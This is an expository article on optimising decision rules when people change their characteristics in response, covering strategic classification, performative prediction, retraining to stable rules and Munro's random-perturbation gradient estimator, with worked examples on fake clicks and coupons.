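# Optimising a decision rule whose inputs respond to it: gradient estimation by random perturbation, and when it converges

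## What is the problem when a rule's inputs respond to the rule?

A decision rule is a formula that turns what an organisation can observe about a person into a score, a price or some other treatment. Banks use such rules to score loan applicants, colleges to rank candidates, and online shops to set prices and hand out coupons. Whoever sets the rule (the planner) normally fits it to past data, assuming that people's behaviour will not change. But people who learn what the rule rewards have a reason to behave differently. The rule's coefficients therefore affect the planner's result both directly, by turning given characteristics into treatments, and indirectly, by changing the characteristics that people show. The planner rarely knows this indirect effect but still has to find good coefficients. One way is to try slightly different coefficients on different people and measure which changes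 improve the result.

An online seller might notice that some browsing patterns go with a high willingness to pay, and replace a uniform price with one based on each customer's browsing history. Evan Munro points out in *Learning to Personalize Treatments When Agents Are Strategic* (2021) that customers can then get a lower price by browsing like someone unwilling to pay much, so the new prices may bring in less revenue than the seller expected. Something similar happened when the Chinese retailer Alibaba offered a promotion to customers who had left a product in their cart for 24 hours. A 2018 study by Zhang and colleagues, described in Munro's *Treatment Allocation with Strategic Agents* (2020), found that customers increasingly left items in their carts that they might otherwise have bought at once.

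### The order of moves

In Munro's model, the planner first announces a vector of coefficients β. Each person who faces the rule (an agent) has a type θ that the planner cannot see. In the pricing case, θ covers how much the customer values the product, how they would browse if nothing depended on it, and how easily they can browse differently. The agent knows β and chooses the characteristics X = x(β, θ) that bring the highest payoff. The planner then applies the rule, which gives the treatment W = w(X; β), here a price. The outcome Y = y(W, θ) follows, here the amount the customer buys. A known function π(W, Y), such as revenue, gives the planner's result from one agent, and the objective Π(β) is the average of π over all types once everyone has responded to β.

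Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and followers choose theirs knowing what it is. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) treats the designer of a classifier as the leader and the person it classifies as the follower. Because the designer commits first, they can take into account how people would respond to a different rule, whereas a planner who moved at the same time as the agents could do no better than fit the rule to their current behaviour. The designer may therefore gain by announcing a rule that is not the best fit to the data that result from it.

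Munro also assumes that agents arrive in batches, where a batch is the n agents who face the rule between two updates. Each batch consists of new people, so nobody has a reason to consider the planner's next update when deciding how to act.

### A gradient in two parts

The gradient of the objective, written ∇Π(β), is a list of slopes, one for each coefficient: how fast Π rises when the planner raises that coefficient slightly and leaves the others alone. If the functions w, x, y and π are all smooth, the chain rule gives Munro's formula, in which E stands for the average over agents:

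∇Π(β) = E[ (∂π/∂w + ∂π/∂y · ∂y/∂w) · (∂w/∂β + ∂w/∂x · ∂x/∂β) ]

The first bracket is the value to the planner of raising one agent's treatment a little. A higher price brings in more per unit and reduces the number of units sold, and the bracket nets the two effects. The second bracket is the change in treatment that follows from a change in β. It has two sources, so the gradient splits into a sum:

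- direct part: E[ (∂π/∂w + ∂π/∂y · ∂y/∂w) · ∂w/∂β ]
- response part: E[ (∂π/∂w + ∂π/∂y · ∂y/∂w) · ∂w/∂x · ∂x/∂β ]

The direct part is the slope with everyone's browsing history held fixed. A planner can estimate it without any theory of how people respond to the rule. The planner wrote down w and π and so knows their derivatives. The planner does not know the effect of price on purchases, ∂y/∂w, but can measure it in an ordinary trial with random prices. In pure prediction problems this effect is zero, because forecasting someone's income does not change it.

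The response part contains one further unknown, ∂x/∂β, which is how much people change their characteristics when the coefficients change. It depends on their payoffs and on the distribution of types, and the planner knows neither. The planner cannot estimate it from data collected under a single β, because that requires comparing what people do under different rules. An analyst who fits a rule by standard methods in effect treats ∂x/∂β as zero.

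In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) draw the same division for whole changes of rule instead of slopes. They use "learning" for a planner doing better on the present data, and "steering" for a planner moving people towards data on which it is easier to do well.

### An example with fake clicks

A content platform predicts the quality of each post from its clicks and gives better placement to posts with higher predictions. Munro simulates this case with distributions simple enough that the best rule can also be worked out by hand.

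Let Z be a post's click measure when its producer does nothing to inflate it, and let Z follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The post's quality is Y = Z + R, where R is a second standard normal variable that clicks do not reveal. Producers can buy fake clicks, and γ, uniform between 0 and 1.5, measures how cheaply each of them can do so. The variables Z, R and γ are independent. The platform's prediction is β0 + β1X, where X is the click measure it observes, and a producer's payoff is the prediction minus the cost of manipulation:

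β0 + β1X − (X − Z)²/(2γ)

The slope of this payoff in X is β1 − (X − Z)/γ. Setting it to zero gives the producer's response, X = Z + γβ1. Producers buy more clicks when clicks carry more weight, and those with a high γ buy the most. With this response in place, the platform's prediction error is

Y − β0 − β1X = (1 − β1)Z + R − β1²γ − β0

The mean of γ is 0.75 and its variance is 1.5²/12 = 0.1875. The average squared error is the variance of the error plus the square of its mean, so the loss is

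L(β) = 1 + (1 − β1)² + 0.1875β1⁴ + (β0 + 0.75β1²)²

The first term, 1, comes from R, and no rule can remove it. The second is the loss from underusing genuine clicks. The third is the noise from some producers inflating more than others, and the last is the average inflation that the intercept β0 does not subtract.

For any β1, L is smallest when β0 = −0.75β1², which makes the last term zero. The slope of the remaining terms in β1 is 2(β1 − 1) + 0.75β1³, which is zero only at β1 ≈ 0.805. The minimum is therefore L ≈ 1.117, with β0 ≈ −0.486.

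| Rule | β0 | β1 | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore clicks | 0 | 0 | 2.000 |
| Best rule if nobody manipulated | 0 | 1 | 1.750 |
| Same weight, corrected intercept | −0.75 | 1 | 1.188 |
| Best rule given the response | −0.486 | 0.805 | 1.117 |

In Munro's simulation of 1,000 periods with 1,000 agents each, the average error was 1.7448 for the rule that ignores manipulation and 1.1176 for the best rule, close to the values in the table. Correcting the intercept by subtracting the average inflation lowers the loss from 1.75 to 1.188, and lowering the weight on clicks then reduces it by only another 0.07. A platform could correct the intercept by monitoring its average error. Adjusting the weight is harder because it requires some knowledge of how producers would behave under a weight they have not yet faced.

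At the best rule, the two parts of the gradient for β1 cancel. If everyone's clicks stayed fixed, raising β1 would reduce the loss at a rate of about 0.195, but the additional fake clicks would increase it at the same rate. The gradient for β0 has no response part, because adding a constant to every prediction doesn't change the reward for an extra click.

The response can also change the shape of the loss. A loss is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so a planner who keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a local minimum that is not the lowest point. Strong convexity also requires the loss to curve upwards at least as much as some fixed quadratic, which guarantees a single lowest point. Strong concavity is the mirror image, for an objective that the planner maximises. With X held fixed, the squared error is convex in β. Dong and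 colleagues warn that a convex loss may stop being convex once agents choose their characteristics in response. This happens in the click example: at β0 = −1, the loss curves downwards in β1 around β1 = 0. The loss still has only one point where the gradient is zero, and that point is the minimum, but a planner who did not know the formula could not be sure of that.

### Why the best weight is below one

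Without manipulation, the platform would give clicks a weight of exactly 1. Fake clicks change this only because producers differ in γ. A high click count may come from a good post or from a producer who buys clicks cheaply, and the platform cannot tell which from X alone. If every producer had the same γ of 0.75, each would add 0.75 clicks at β1 = 1, the platform would subtract 0.75 from every prediction, and the loss would be back at 1.

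A lower weight gives producers less reason to buy clicks, which leaves less of this noise in X. At β1 = 1, the term (1 − β1)² is at its minimum, so reducing β1 slightly barely raises it, while 0.1875β1⁴ falls at a rate of 0.75. The best weight is therefore below 1.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, prove a general version for linear rules and responses of the same form as in the click example. That example is a special case of their model with R added. The best weight is positive but smaller than any positive weight that is stable, meaning best for the data it produces. They also show that the planner should knowingly underuse the data. In the click example, once producers have responded to the best weight of 0.805, a regression of quality on clicks gives a coefficient of about 0.892. Refitting the rule to that regression would appear to lower the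 loss from 1.117 to 1.108, but producers would then buy more clicks and the loss would rise to about 1.134.

With several characteristics, the planner also has to decide how to spread the weight among them. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies this with the same kind of response. When the errors in the different characteristics are uncorrelated, a characteristic deserves more weight if its unmanipulated value is a more accurate guide to quality, and less if people differ more in their ability to distort it. How much people distort it on average does not affect accuracy, because the planner can subtract the average. The problem changes when one body issues the score and another decides, as when the credit-scoring company FICO supplies lenders. The best score then gives some characteristics less weight than the resulting data would justify and others more, because the lender will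 follow only a score that is right on average. A planner who also makes the decision does not face that constraint and puts a lower weight on every characteristic.

Frankel and Kartik work out several exceptions to the advice to reduce the weight. One is when the people with the lowest natural values manipulate the most, which may happen if sellers who pay for fake reviews also cut corners on their products. Manipulation then narrows the spread of observed values, and the planner may need a weight above 1 to widen it again. In the click example, this would require a correlation between Z and γ below about −0.87, which is rather extreme. Another exception depends on what the planner wants to know. If a college cares enough about a student's ability to prepare for a test, as well as prior knowledge, it should put more weight on the test than a stable rule would. The planner may also value the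 response for its own sake. Munro cites a study by Jin and Vasserman of an insurance programme that ties discounts to monitored driving, in which drivers who opted in drove more safely once they were monitored. An insurer that set its discounts by accuracy alone would miss that gain.

### Earlier forms of the problem

Economists recognised this problem long before anyone set prices from browsing data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict. The best-known statement of the problem is Robert Lucas's 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, which criticised the use of large forecasting models to compare economic policies. The equations in those models summarise decisions that households and firms made under the policies of the time. When the government changes its policy,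 people revise their decisions and the estimated equations shift. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run, but argued that this was no evidence that they were useful for choosing between policies. Munro describes the problem of a planner targeting treatments as a type of Lucas critique. The parallel is close because in both cases a relationship that held under the old rule fails when someone uses it to choose a new one.

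Computer scientists took up the problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own more books. If a school selected pupils on this basis, parents would soon buy books without reading them. In the paper's game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects, and a player called Contestant may then alter his characteristics at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he moves to the cheapest acceptable position if getting there costs less than 2, and otherwise stays put. His response can therefore jump when the classifier changes slightly, whereas the producer's purchase of clicks varied smoothly. The average response over many people with different costs may still be smooth, but the gradient formula above does not cover this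 case because it needs a derivative of each person's response.

Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods that come close to the best classifier when costs have a simple form, roughly a term that depends on the new position minus a term that depends on the old one. For general costs, they show that finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can do it unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) later placed strategic classification within a broader framework in which the data may also depend on the rule in other ways.

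Unlike most real planners, Jury knows Contestant's cost of changing. Dong and colleagues drop this assumption. In their version, agents arrive one at a time, each with private costs and private original characteristics. The designer sees only the characteristics each agent chooses to present and, afterwards, the agent's true class.

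## Why do retraining and ordinary randomised trials miss the best rule?

A planner whose rule starts to perform badly will usually retrain it. The planner collects data on the people who faced the rule, finds the coefficients that would have done best on those data, and deploys them as the new rule. Planners also run randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance to measure their effects. Both methods can improve a rule a great deal, but neither measures how people's characteristics would change under different coefficients, so a planner who relies on them can settle on a rule that is not the best.

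### Retraining the click rule

Suppose that the platform in the click example starts with the best rule for unmanipulated posts, β0 = 0 and β1 = 1. Producers buy fake clicks, and the loss is 1.75. The platform then regresses quality on the clicks it observed. The slope of this regression is the covariance of quality and clicks divided by the variance of clicks. The covariance is 1, because quality and observed clicks have only the genuine clicks Z in common. The variance is 1 + 0.1875β1², where the second term comes from differences in how many fake clicks producers buy. Each refit therefore replaces β1 with

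1/(1 + 0.1875β1²)

and sets the intercept to remove the average inflation in the latest data.

| Round | β0 | β1 | Loss L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.750 |
| 2 | −0.632 | 0.842 | 1.129 |
| 3 | −0.557 | 0.883 | 1.128 |
| Limit | −0.574 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| Best rule | −0.486 | 0.805 | 1.117 |

The weight overshoots, swings back and soon settles near 0.875. In Munro's simulation, retraining had an average error of 1.1261, close to the limit in the table.

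At this limit, the direct part of the gradient is zero because the platform has just minimised the error with everyone's clicks held fixed. The response part is positive, because a slightly higher β1 leads each producer to buy more clicks in proportion to γ, and the platform already overrates the posts of the producers with the highest γ. The extra clicks raise the loss at a rate of 0.375β1³, or about 0.25, which matches the full slope given by 2(β1 − 1) + 0.75β1³. The platform could therefore reduce its loss by lowering the weight, but the regression doesn't show this, because 0.875 is the slope that minimises the error on the current data.

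### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues generalised this problem and called it performative prediction, because the predictions help to produce the data. They write D(β) for the distribution of characteristics and outcomes that results when the planner deploys β, and call D the distribution map. If ℓ(z; β) is the loss on one data point z, the planner's loss is its average over data drawn from D(β). An optimal rule minimises this average, taking into account that β affects both the loss on each data point and the distribution of the data. A stable rule βS minimises the average of ℓ(z; β) over data drawn from D(βS), with that distribution held fixed as β varies, so retraining on the data it produces returns the same rule.

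Whether retraining reaches a stable rule depends on how strongly the data respond to changes in the rule. The sensitivity ε limits this response, so that moving the coefficients by a distance r moves the distribution of the data by at most εr. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points must be shifted to turn one distribution into the other. In the click example, ε is 0.75 because raising β1 by 0.1 adds an average of 0.075 clicks per post.

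Their theorem also depends on two numbers that describe the loss when the data are fixed. The first is its curvature, c: the loss is strongly convex and bends upwards at least as fast as the quadratic cβ²/2. The second is its smoothness, s: the slope of the loss in β changes by at most s for each unit of change in the data or in β. If two rules are a distance r apart, the data they produce differ by at most εr, so the slopes of the two fitting problems differ by at most sεr. Each problem has curvature of at least c, so their solutions are at most (εs/c)r apart. If ε < c/s, every refit therefore brings the two rules closer together, and retraining converges to a single stable rule from any starting point. With εs/c = 0.5, for example, ten refits reduce the distance to the stable rule by a factor of about a thousand.

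Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions does not hold. Suppose that the outcome is 1 when the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, and that the planner wants to minimise squared error. A prediction of 0 makes the outcome 1, so the planner changes the prediction to 1, which makes the outcome 0. Retraining alternates between the two predictions for ever, and no stable rule exists. Retraining can also alternate when the loss is linear in β, however weak the response, because without curvature a tiny change in the data can move the solution from one end of the range to the other.

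The click example does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because squared error is not smooth in the required sense when click counts have no upper limit. Retraining still converges there because γ does not vary much across producers, but it stops converging once the variance of γ exceeds 4. If γ were uniform between 0 and 10, the weight would eventually alternate between about 0.86 and 0.14. The platform would deploy the high weight just after a round with few fake clicks, so it would subtract far too little inflation. Its loss in those rounds would be about 15, compared with 2 if it ignored clicks.

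### How far a stable rule can be from the best one

When retraining does converge, Perdomo and colleagues limit how far the result can be from an optimal rule. Let K be the most that the loss on a data point can change per unit of change in the data. Then the distance between any stable rule and any optimal rule is at most

2Kε/c

The proof evaluates the optimal rule, which lies at distance r from the stable one, on the data that each rule produces. On the stable rule's data, the optimal rule's loss exceeds the stable rule's by at least cr²/2, because of the curvature. On its own data, the optimal rule's loss is no higher than the stable rule's loss on the stable rule's data. The optimal rule's loss can differ between the two sets of data by at most Kεr. So cr²/2 is at most Kεr, which gives the bound r ≤ 2Kε/c. If the loss also changes by at most M per unit of change in the coefficients,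 the stable rule's loss is within 2Kε(M + Kε)/c of the best.

This is reassuring if the response is weak and K is small. It can also be useless, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows with a simple construction. In a numerical version, there is one coefficient β between −1 and 1, every data point lies at z = 0.75β, and the loss is β²/2 − βz. Both c and s are 1 and ε is 0.75, so the convergence theorem applies. Each refit replaces β with 0.75β, so retraining converges to zero. But substituting z = 0.75β into the loss gives −0.25β², which is highest at zero, so retraining converges to the worst rule available. The optimal rules, β = −1 and β = 1, are at a distance of 1 from the stable rule. The bound allows a distance of 1.5, so it doesn't exclude any β in the permitted range.

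This kind of construction works whenever ε is between c/(2s) and c/s. Miller and colleagues show that when ε is below c/(2s), the planner's loss is convex if the distribution map meets a further condition.

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example where the best rule makes more extreme predictions than the stable one, the opposite of what happens with clicks. A characteristic X is 1 or −1 with equal chance, and the planner predicts a yes-or-no outcome whose probability partly follows the prediction. The predicted probability is ½ + βX, and the true one is ½ + μX + εβX. A stable rule has to match the probabilities it produces, which requires β = μ/(1 − ε). The rule with the lowest squared error has β = μ/(1 − 2ε). When μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable rule has β = 0.25 and a loss of about 0.188, while the best rule has β = 0.33 and a loss of about 0.183. The best rule gets the probabilities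 wrong, but it pushes outcomes closer to certainty, which makes them easier to predict. Whether a stable rule's weights are too large or too small therefore depends on how people respond, so a planner cannot correct them simply by lowering every weight.

### Munro's theorem on fixed points

Munro argues that a stable rule is not optimal in his more general setting, where the planner chooses treatments as well as predictions. His Theorem 3 relies on monotonicity assumptions, which ensure that people's responses to a change in the coefficients shift their treatments on average, meaning that E[∂w/∂x · ∂x/∂β] in the gradient formula is not zero.

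The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a stable rule is also optimal. Because it is stable, the direct part of the gradient is zero. Because it is optimal, the whole gradient is zero. Subtracting one from the other leaves a response part of zero:

E[ (∂π/∂w + ∂π/∂y · ∂y/∂w) · ∂w/∂x · ∂x/∂β ] = 0

Munro concludes that E[∂w/∂x · ∂x/∂β] must then be zero too, which contradicts the assumption.

The last step does not follow, because the first bracket, the value to the planner of raising one agent's treatment, can be positive for some agents and negative for others. The product can then average to zero even if everyone's treatment moves in the same direction. This happens in the click example if every producer has the same γ. A higher weight still raises everyone's clicks and predictions, as the assumption requires, but retraining reaches the best rule because the remaining errors come only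 from R, which is unrelated to how many clicks a producer buys.

The argument does show that a stable rule is not optimal if the response part is nonzero at that rule. It normally is nonzero, because the response part is zero only if the agents whose treatments shift most are, on balance, neither overtreated nor undertreated. With clicks, it is zero only if all producers have the same γ.

### What a trial of treatments leaves out

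Munro uses an online seller who offers a $5 coupon to illustrate why a randomised trial isn't enough. Half the customers always buy, and each earns the seller $10 without a coupon or $5 with one. The other half buy only if they get a coupon, and then only three times in four. These customers always leave the product in their cart for a few minutes. The customers who always buy would naturally check out at once, but they can also leave the product in the cart, at a personal cost that is uniformly distributed between $0 and $10.

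Suppose the seller first gives coupons to a random half of all customers. Leaving the product in the cart does not affect anybody's chance of a coupon, so only the reluctant customers do it. The seller finds that a coupon raises profit by $3.75 on customers who left the product in the cart and lowers it by $5 on the rest. These results suggest giving coupons to everyone in the first group and nobody else, which would earn $6.875 per customer if behaviour stayed the same. But once the seller announces this rule, half of those who always buy start leaving the product in their carts, and profit is only $5.625 per customer.

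A second trial, run under the new rule, would not reveal a better one. A coupon still raises profit by an average of $0.83 among customers who now leave the product in the cart, and still lowers it by $5 among the rest. The seller would therefore conclude that the rule is right, although it is only stable and not optimal. If the seller gave coupons to only 75 per cent of those who left the product in the cart, fewer people would imitate the reluctant customers and profit would rise to $5.703.

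The second trial measures only part of the gradient. Let q be the chance of a coupon for a customer who leaves the product in the cart, with no coupons for anyone else. When q is 1, the direct part of the slope of profit in q is 0.625, because three quarters of customers are in this group and a coupon adds an average of $0.83 to the profit on each. The response part is −1.25, because a higher q leads more customers who would have paid full price to leave the product in the cart. The total is −0.625, so the seller should lower q. The trial estimates the 0.625 accurately but provides no information about the −1.25, because everybody in it chose their behaviour under the same q.

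To learn the response part, the seller has to vary q. It could tell some customers that a product left in the cart always brings a coupon, and others that it does so 90 per cent of the time. The two groups would behave differently, and average profit would be $5.625 in the first and $5.675 in the second. The difference includes the effects of both giving fewer coupons and attracting fewer imitators, so the seller would learn that a lower q is better without having to model why. More generally, Munro recommends randomising how the treatment depends on characteristics, instead of randomising the treatment.

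In the click example, if the platform added a random number to each prediction, a producer's reward for an extra click would still be β1. Every producer would buy as many clicks as before and quality would not change, so the platform would learn nothing that helped it choose β1. If it instead gave producers slightly different weights and told each producer its weight, their purchases would differ by γ times the difference in weights.

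### What retraining does well

Unlike an experiment of this kind, retraining does not require the planner to treat people differently at random or to apply coefficients that look worse on the current data. A stable rule also fits the people it is applied to, so a planner who reaches one has no reason to keep retraining. The loss from stopping there may be small. In the click example, the first rule's loss exceeds the best rule's by 0.633, and retraining removes all but 0.009 of that. If γ ranged only from 0 to 0.75, the remaining gap would be about 0.001. A platform might reasonably decide that such a small gap doesn't justify an experiment, although it could not work out the size of the gap from retraining alone.

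Most research on performative prediction has aimed for stable rules because, as *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes, finding optimal ones requires much stricter conditions, such as distributional assumptions that make the planner's loss convex.

Even stable rules can be hard to find if people respond strongly. The retraining theorem applies only when the ratio εs/c is below 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that once the ratio is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable rule is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists doubt that a fast algorithm for this exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, say the assumption of a weak, smooth response is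 plainly false in many applications. For instance, when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold, a tiny change in a prediction can produce a jump in the patient's outcome.

Farina and Perdomo get around this by letting the planner draw a rule at random from a fixed set. The mixture is stable if no single rule would have done better on the pooled data from the whole set. In the earlier example where retraining alternates forever, the planner could choose with equal chance between predicting one half and predicting slightly less. The outcome would then be 0 or 1 equally often, so the best single prediction would be one half. For a convex loss, their algorithm finds an approximately stable mixture however people respond. The number of rules it has to deploy grows only in proportion to the number of coefficients and the logarithm of the required accuracy, up to smaller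 logarithmic factors. This matters to a company that collects data every day but can change its model only a few dozen times a year. When εs/c is at most 1, the average of the mixture's coefficients is itself a stable rule. In the example from Miller and colleagues, that average would again be the worst rule, so even with a better algorithm for finding stability, the planner still has to decide whether stability is what it wants.

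Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a different reason why retraining may work under strong feedback. Suppose a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and shows videos with high predictions more prominently, so that average watch time is the video's quality plus 1.5 times the prediction. Ordinary retraining then diverges, because each refit multiplies any error by 1.5. If the platform adds a penalty equal to the square of the prediction, each refit multiplies the error by 0.75. Predictions settle at twice the quality and actual watch times at four times the quality, so the platform ranks the videos correctly but predicts only half the actual watch times. Hardt's analysis lets the mix of characteristics change freely, but it requires the average outcome at given characteristics to follow a formula of this kind. Fake clicks do not fit such a formula,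 because the more producers inflate their click counts, the lower the average quality of posts with a given count.

The video example belongs to a branch of the field in which the prediction changes the outcome. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) calls this outcome performativity and treats the outcome as depending on both a person's characteristics and the prediction they receive. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives two hospital examples. A prediction that a patient will probably return soon after discharge may prompt extra care that prevents the return. A prediction that a patient will probably die may come true because it leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. In the second case, a model could fit its own data well while doing harm, and retraining would not reveal the harm because the deaths confirm the predictions.

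Fybish and Susnjak also distinguish changes that a model causes from changes with other causes, such as an ageing population. Most earlier theory dealt with only one of the two. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model both together. In round t, a share αt of the data comes from an outside distribution Pt that may change over time, and the remaining 1 − αt comes from D(β). The stable and optimal rules can then change from round to round, so the planner has to keep tracking them.

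The outside data relax the condition for retraining to work from ε < c/s to ε < c/((1 − α)s), where α is the smallest outside share in any round. If at least half the data never respond to the rule, retraining still works when the rest respond twice as strongly. But the outside data can also make the stable rule drift. Lee and Zrnic measure performance by adding up, over all rounds, how much the planner's loss exceeds that of the current stable rule. This total is at most a constant times the planner's initial distance from the stable rule plus the total distance that the stable rule moves. They also ran a simulation based on credit data from 30,000 people, in which some applicants adjust their characteristics and others don't. When the outside group changed at random each round, retraining did better if that group's share shrank quickly. When the outside group stayed the same, a larger share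 helped.

Honest participants can also slow retraining. If half the producers in the click example never bought fake clicks and the other half behaved as before, the variance of γ would rise from 0.1875 to about 0.234, because the platform would face a mixture of honest producers and manipulators. Near the stable rule, each refit would remove about 71 per cent of the remaining distance between β1 and its stable value, instead of 75 per cent. The stable weight would fall to 0.854 and the best weight to about 0.78.

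## How does perturbing the coefficients reveal the gradient?

To estimate the full gradient in Munro's method, the planner moves every coefficient slightly up or down at random, separately for each agent. The planner then tells each agent the resulting rule and checks which movements coincided with better results. Wager and Xu (2019) earlier used the same technique in *Experimenting in Equilibrium* to find the best payment for suppliers in a marketplace. Munro adapted it from a single price to rules that treat people differently.

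### The algorithm step by step

The planner starts with some coefficients β, such as the best ones for past data, and chooses a batch size n, a perturbation size h, a step size η and a number of rounds. The rule has K coefficients. Round t then goes as follows:

1. A batch of n new agents arrives.
2. For each agent i, the planner draws K random signs, one for each coefficient. Each sign is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and εᵢ is the vector of these signs.
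3. The planner announces the rule β + hεᵢ to agent i.
4. The agent responds to that rule by choosing characteristics. The planner applies the same rule to them, observes the outcome and records the result πᵢ.
5. Once the whole batch has passed through, the planner regresses the results on the perturbations. If Q is the table whose rows are hεᵢ and π is the list of results, the fitted slopes are Γ = (Q′Q)⁻¹Q′π.
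6. The planner replaces β with β + 2ηΓ/(t + 1) and begins the next round.

The multiplier in the last step is η in the first round, 2η/3 in the second and η/2 in the third, so later batches move the coefficients less. The regression uses only the signs and the results, so the planner never has to estimate how agents choose their characteristics or how the treatment affects the outcome.

### Why the slopes approximate the gradient

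A sign multiplied by itself is always 1, and the product of two independent signs is 0 on average. In matrix notation, E[εε′] = I, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a large batch, Q′Q is therefore close to nh²I, and the regression formula reduces to

Γ ≈ (1/nh) Σ εᵢπᵢ

For any one coefficient, the gradient estimate is the average result of the agents assigned a plus, minus the average result of those assigned a minus, divided by 2h. The planner assigned the signs at random, so the two groups are alike apart from the rules they faced.

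The average result of agents who face β + hε is Π(β + hε). A Taylor expansion around β gives

Π(β + hε) = Π(β) + h ε′∇Π(β) + (h²/2) ε′Hε + terms of order h³

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. To find what the slopes are on average, multiply each term by ε/h and take the mean over the random signs:

- The constant Π(β) drops out, because E[ε] = 0.
- The gradient term becomes E[εε′]∇Π(β), which is ∇Π(β) itself.
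- The H term drops out, because it contains products of three signs, and these average to zero.
- The remaining terms are of order h².

The slopes therefore equal the gradient on average, apart from a bias of order h². The gradient includes the response part because Π(β + hε) is the average result after agents have responded to β + hε.

The expansion requires Π to be smooth, but individual responses need not be. In the coupon example, a customer who would buy anyway either leaves the product in the cart or checks out at once, so each customer's behaviour jumps. Because customers' costs differ, however, average profit is a smooth function of the coupon probability q, namely 5 + 1.875q − 1.25q². Suppose the seller sets q at 1 for half the customers and 0.8 for the other half. Average profits are $5.625 and $5.70, which gives a slope of −0.375. This equals the derivative at q = 0.9 because the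 bias is zero when the objective is quadratic. The method therefore works in cases that the gradient formula with ∂x/∂β does not cover.

### One step at the naive rule

Suppose the content platform starts from the best rule for unmanipulated posts, β0 = 0 and β1 = 1, and sets h = 0.1. It has two coefficients and so four possible combinations of signs. In a batch of 1,000, about 250 producers face each of the four rules. Their average losses, leaving aside sampling error, are:

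| β0 | β1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.300 |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 1.937 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.634 |
| −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.391 |

The average loss is 2.118 for producers with the higher weight and 1.512 for those with the lower one. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives a slope of 3.03 for β1. The same calculation for β0 gives 1.515.

The true derivative with respect to β1 is 3.0, and half of it is direct. With clicks fixed at X = Z + γ, the prediction error is R − γ, and the expected squared error changes with β1 at a rate of −2E[(Z + γ)(R − γ)] = 2E[γ²] = 1.5. The other half comes from the producers' response. When β1 rises by a small amount, each producer buys γ times that amount of extra clicks, and each extra click raises the prediction by 1, which adds another 2E[γ²]. The true derivative with respect to β0 is 1.5, all of it direct.

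The biases are thus 0.03 and 0.015. The second would be zero under Munro's proof, which compares the objective with one coefficient moved up and then down, as if the others stayed fixed. The algorithm moves all the coefficients at once, which produces the bias of 0.015. The proof's conclusion still holds, because this bias also shrinks in proportion to h².

The announcement in step 3 is essential. If the platform secretly applied weights of 1.1 and 0.9, producers would keep buying clicks as if the weight were 1. The fitted slope would then average exactly 1.5, the direct part, which the platform could have calculated without an experiment.

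Sampling error is a much bigger problem than bias here. The standard error of a slope is roughly s/(h√n), where s is the residual standard deviation. Squared errors vary a lot from post to post, so s is about 2.4. With h√n = 3.16, the standard error for β1 is 0.77. A single batch of 1,000 would clearly show that the weight is too high, since a slope of 3.03 is nearly four standard errors from zero. The same batch would be barely enough to distinguish a slope of 3.0 from one of 1.5, and so to show that the response matters.

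The figure of 0.77 assumes a regression with an intercept, which Munro's printed formula does not have. Without one, the standard error rises to 0.96. The number of producers who draw a plus typically differs from 500 by about 16, so one group has about 32 more members than the other. Each extra member contributes an average loss of about 1.8 to the sum Σεᵢπᵢ, and a regression without an intercept counts this as part of the coefficient. The error therefore depends on where the planner sets the zero of its scale. If the platform recorded 100 minus the squared error, the gradient would only change sign, but the standard error without an intercept would rise to about 31. With an intercept it would still be 0.77, which is a good reason to add one.

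With η = 0.05, the platform's first step would on average lower β1 to about 0.85 and β0 to about −0.08. The loss would fall from 1.75 to about 1.34. Retraining lowers the loss further in its first round, to 1.129, because it corrects the whole intercept at once. The experiment also raises the loss slightly while it runs, since the four perturbed rules average 1.815 instead of 1.750.

Retraining stops at the stable rule, β1 = 0.875, where the gradient estimate becomes more useful but harder to obtain. The true slope there is about 0.25, while the standard error from 1,000 producers is still about 0.52. The platform would therefore need many batches, or a very large one, to establish that the weight should fall further.

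### Older estimators of the same kind

Statisticians were estimating slopes from noisy measurements long before anyone applied the idea to strategic agents. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz published a method in 1952 for finding the maximum of a function of one variable. In the form given by *An Adaptive Multidimensional Version of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, and with Π̂ for a noisy measurement of Π, each step is

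βₜ₊₁ = βₜ + aₜ [Π̂(βₜ + cₜ) − Π̂(βₜ − cₜ)] / cₜ

The planner measures the result with the coefficient slightly above and slightly below its current value, then moves it towards the better side. The sequence aₜ sets the step size, and cₜ sets the perturbation size. Dividing by cₜ instead of 2cₜ only doubles the step. Julius Blum extended the method to several variables in 1954, which is why the title of *A companion for the Kiefer--Wolfowitz--Blum stochastic approximation algorithm* includes all three names.

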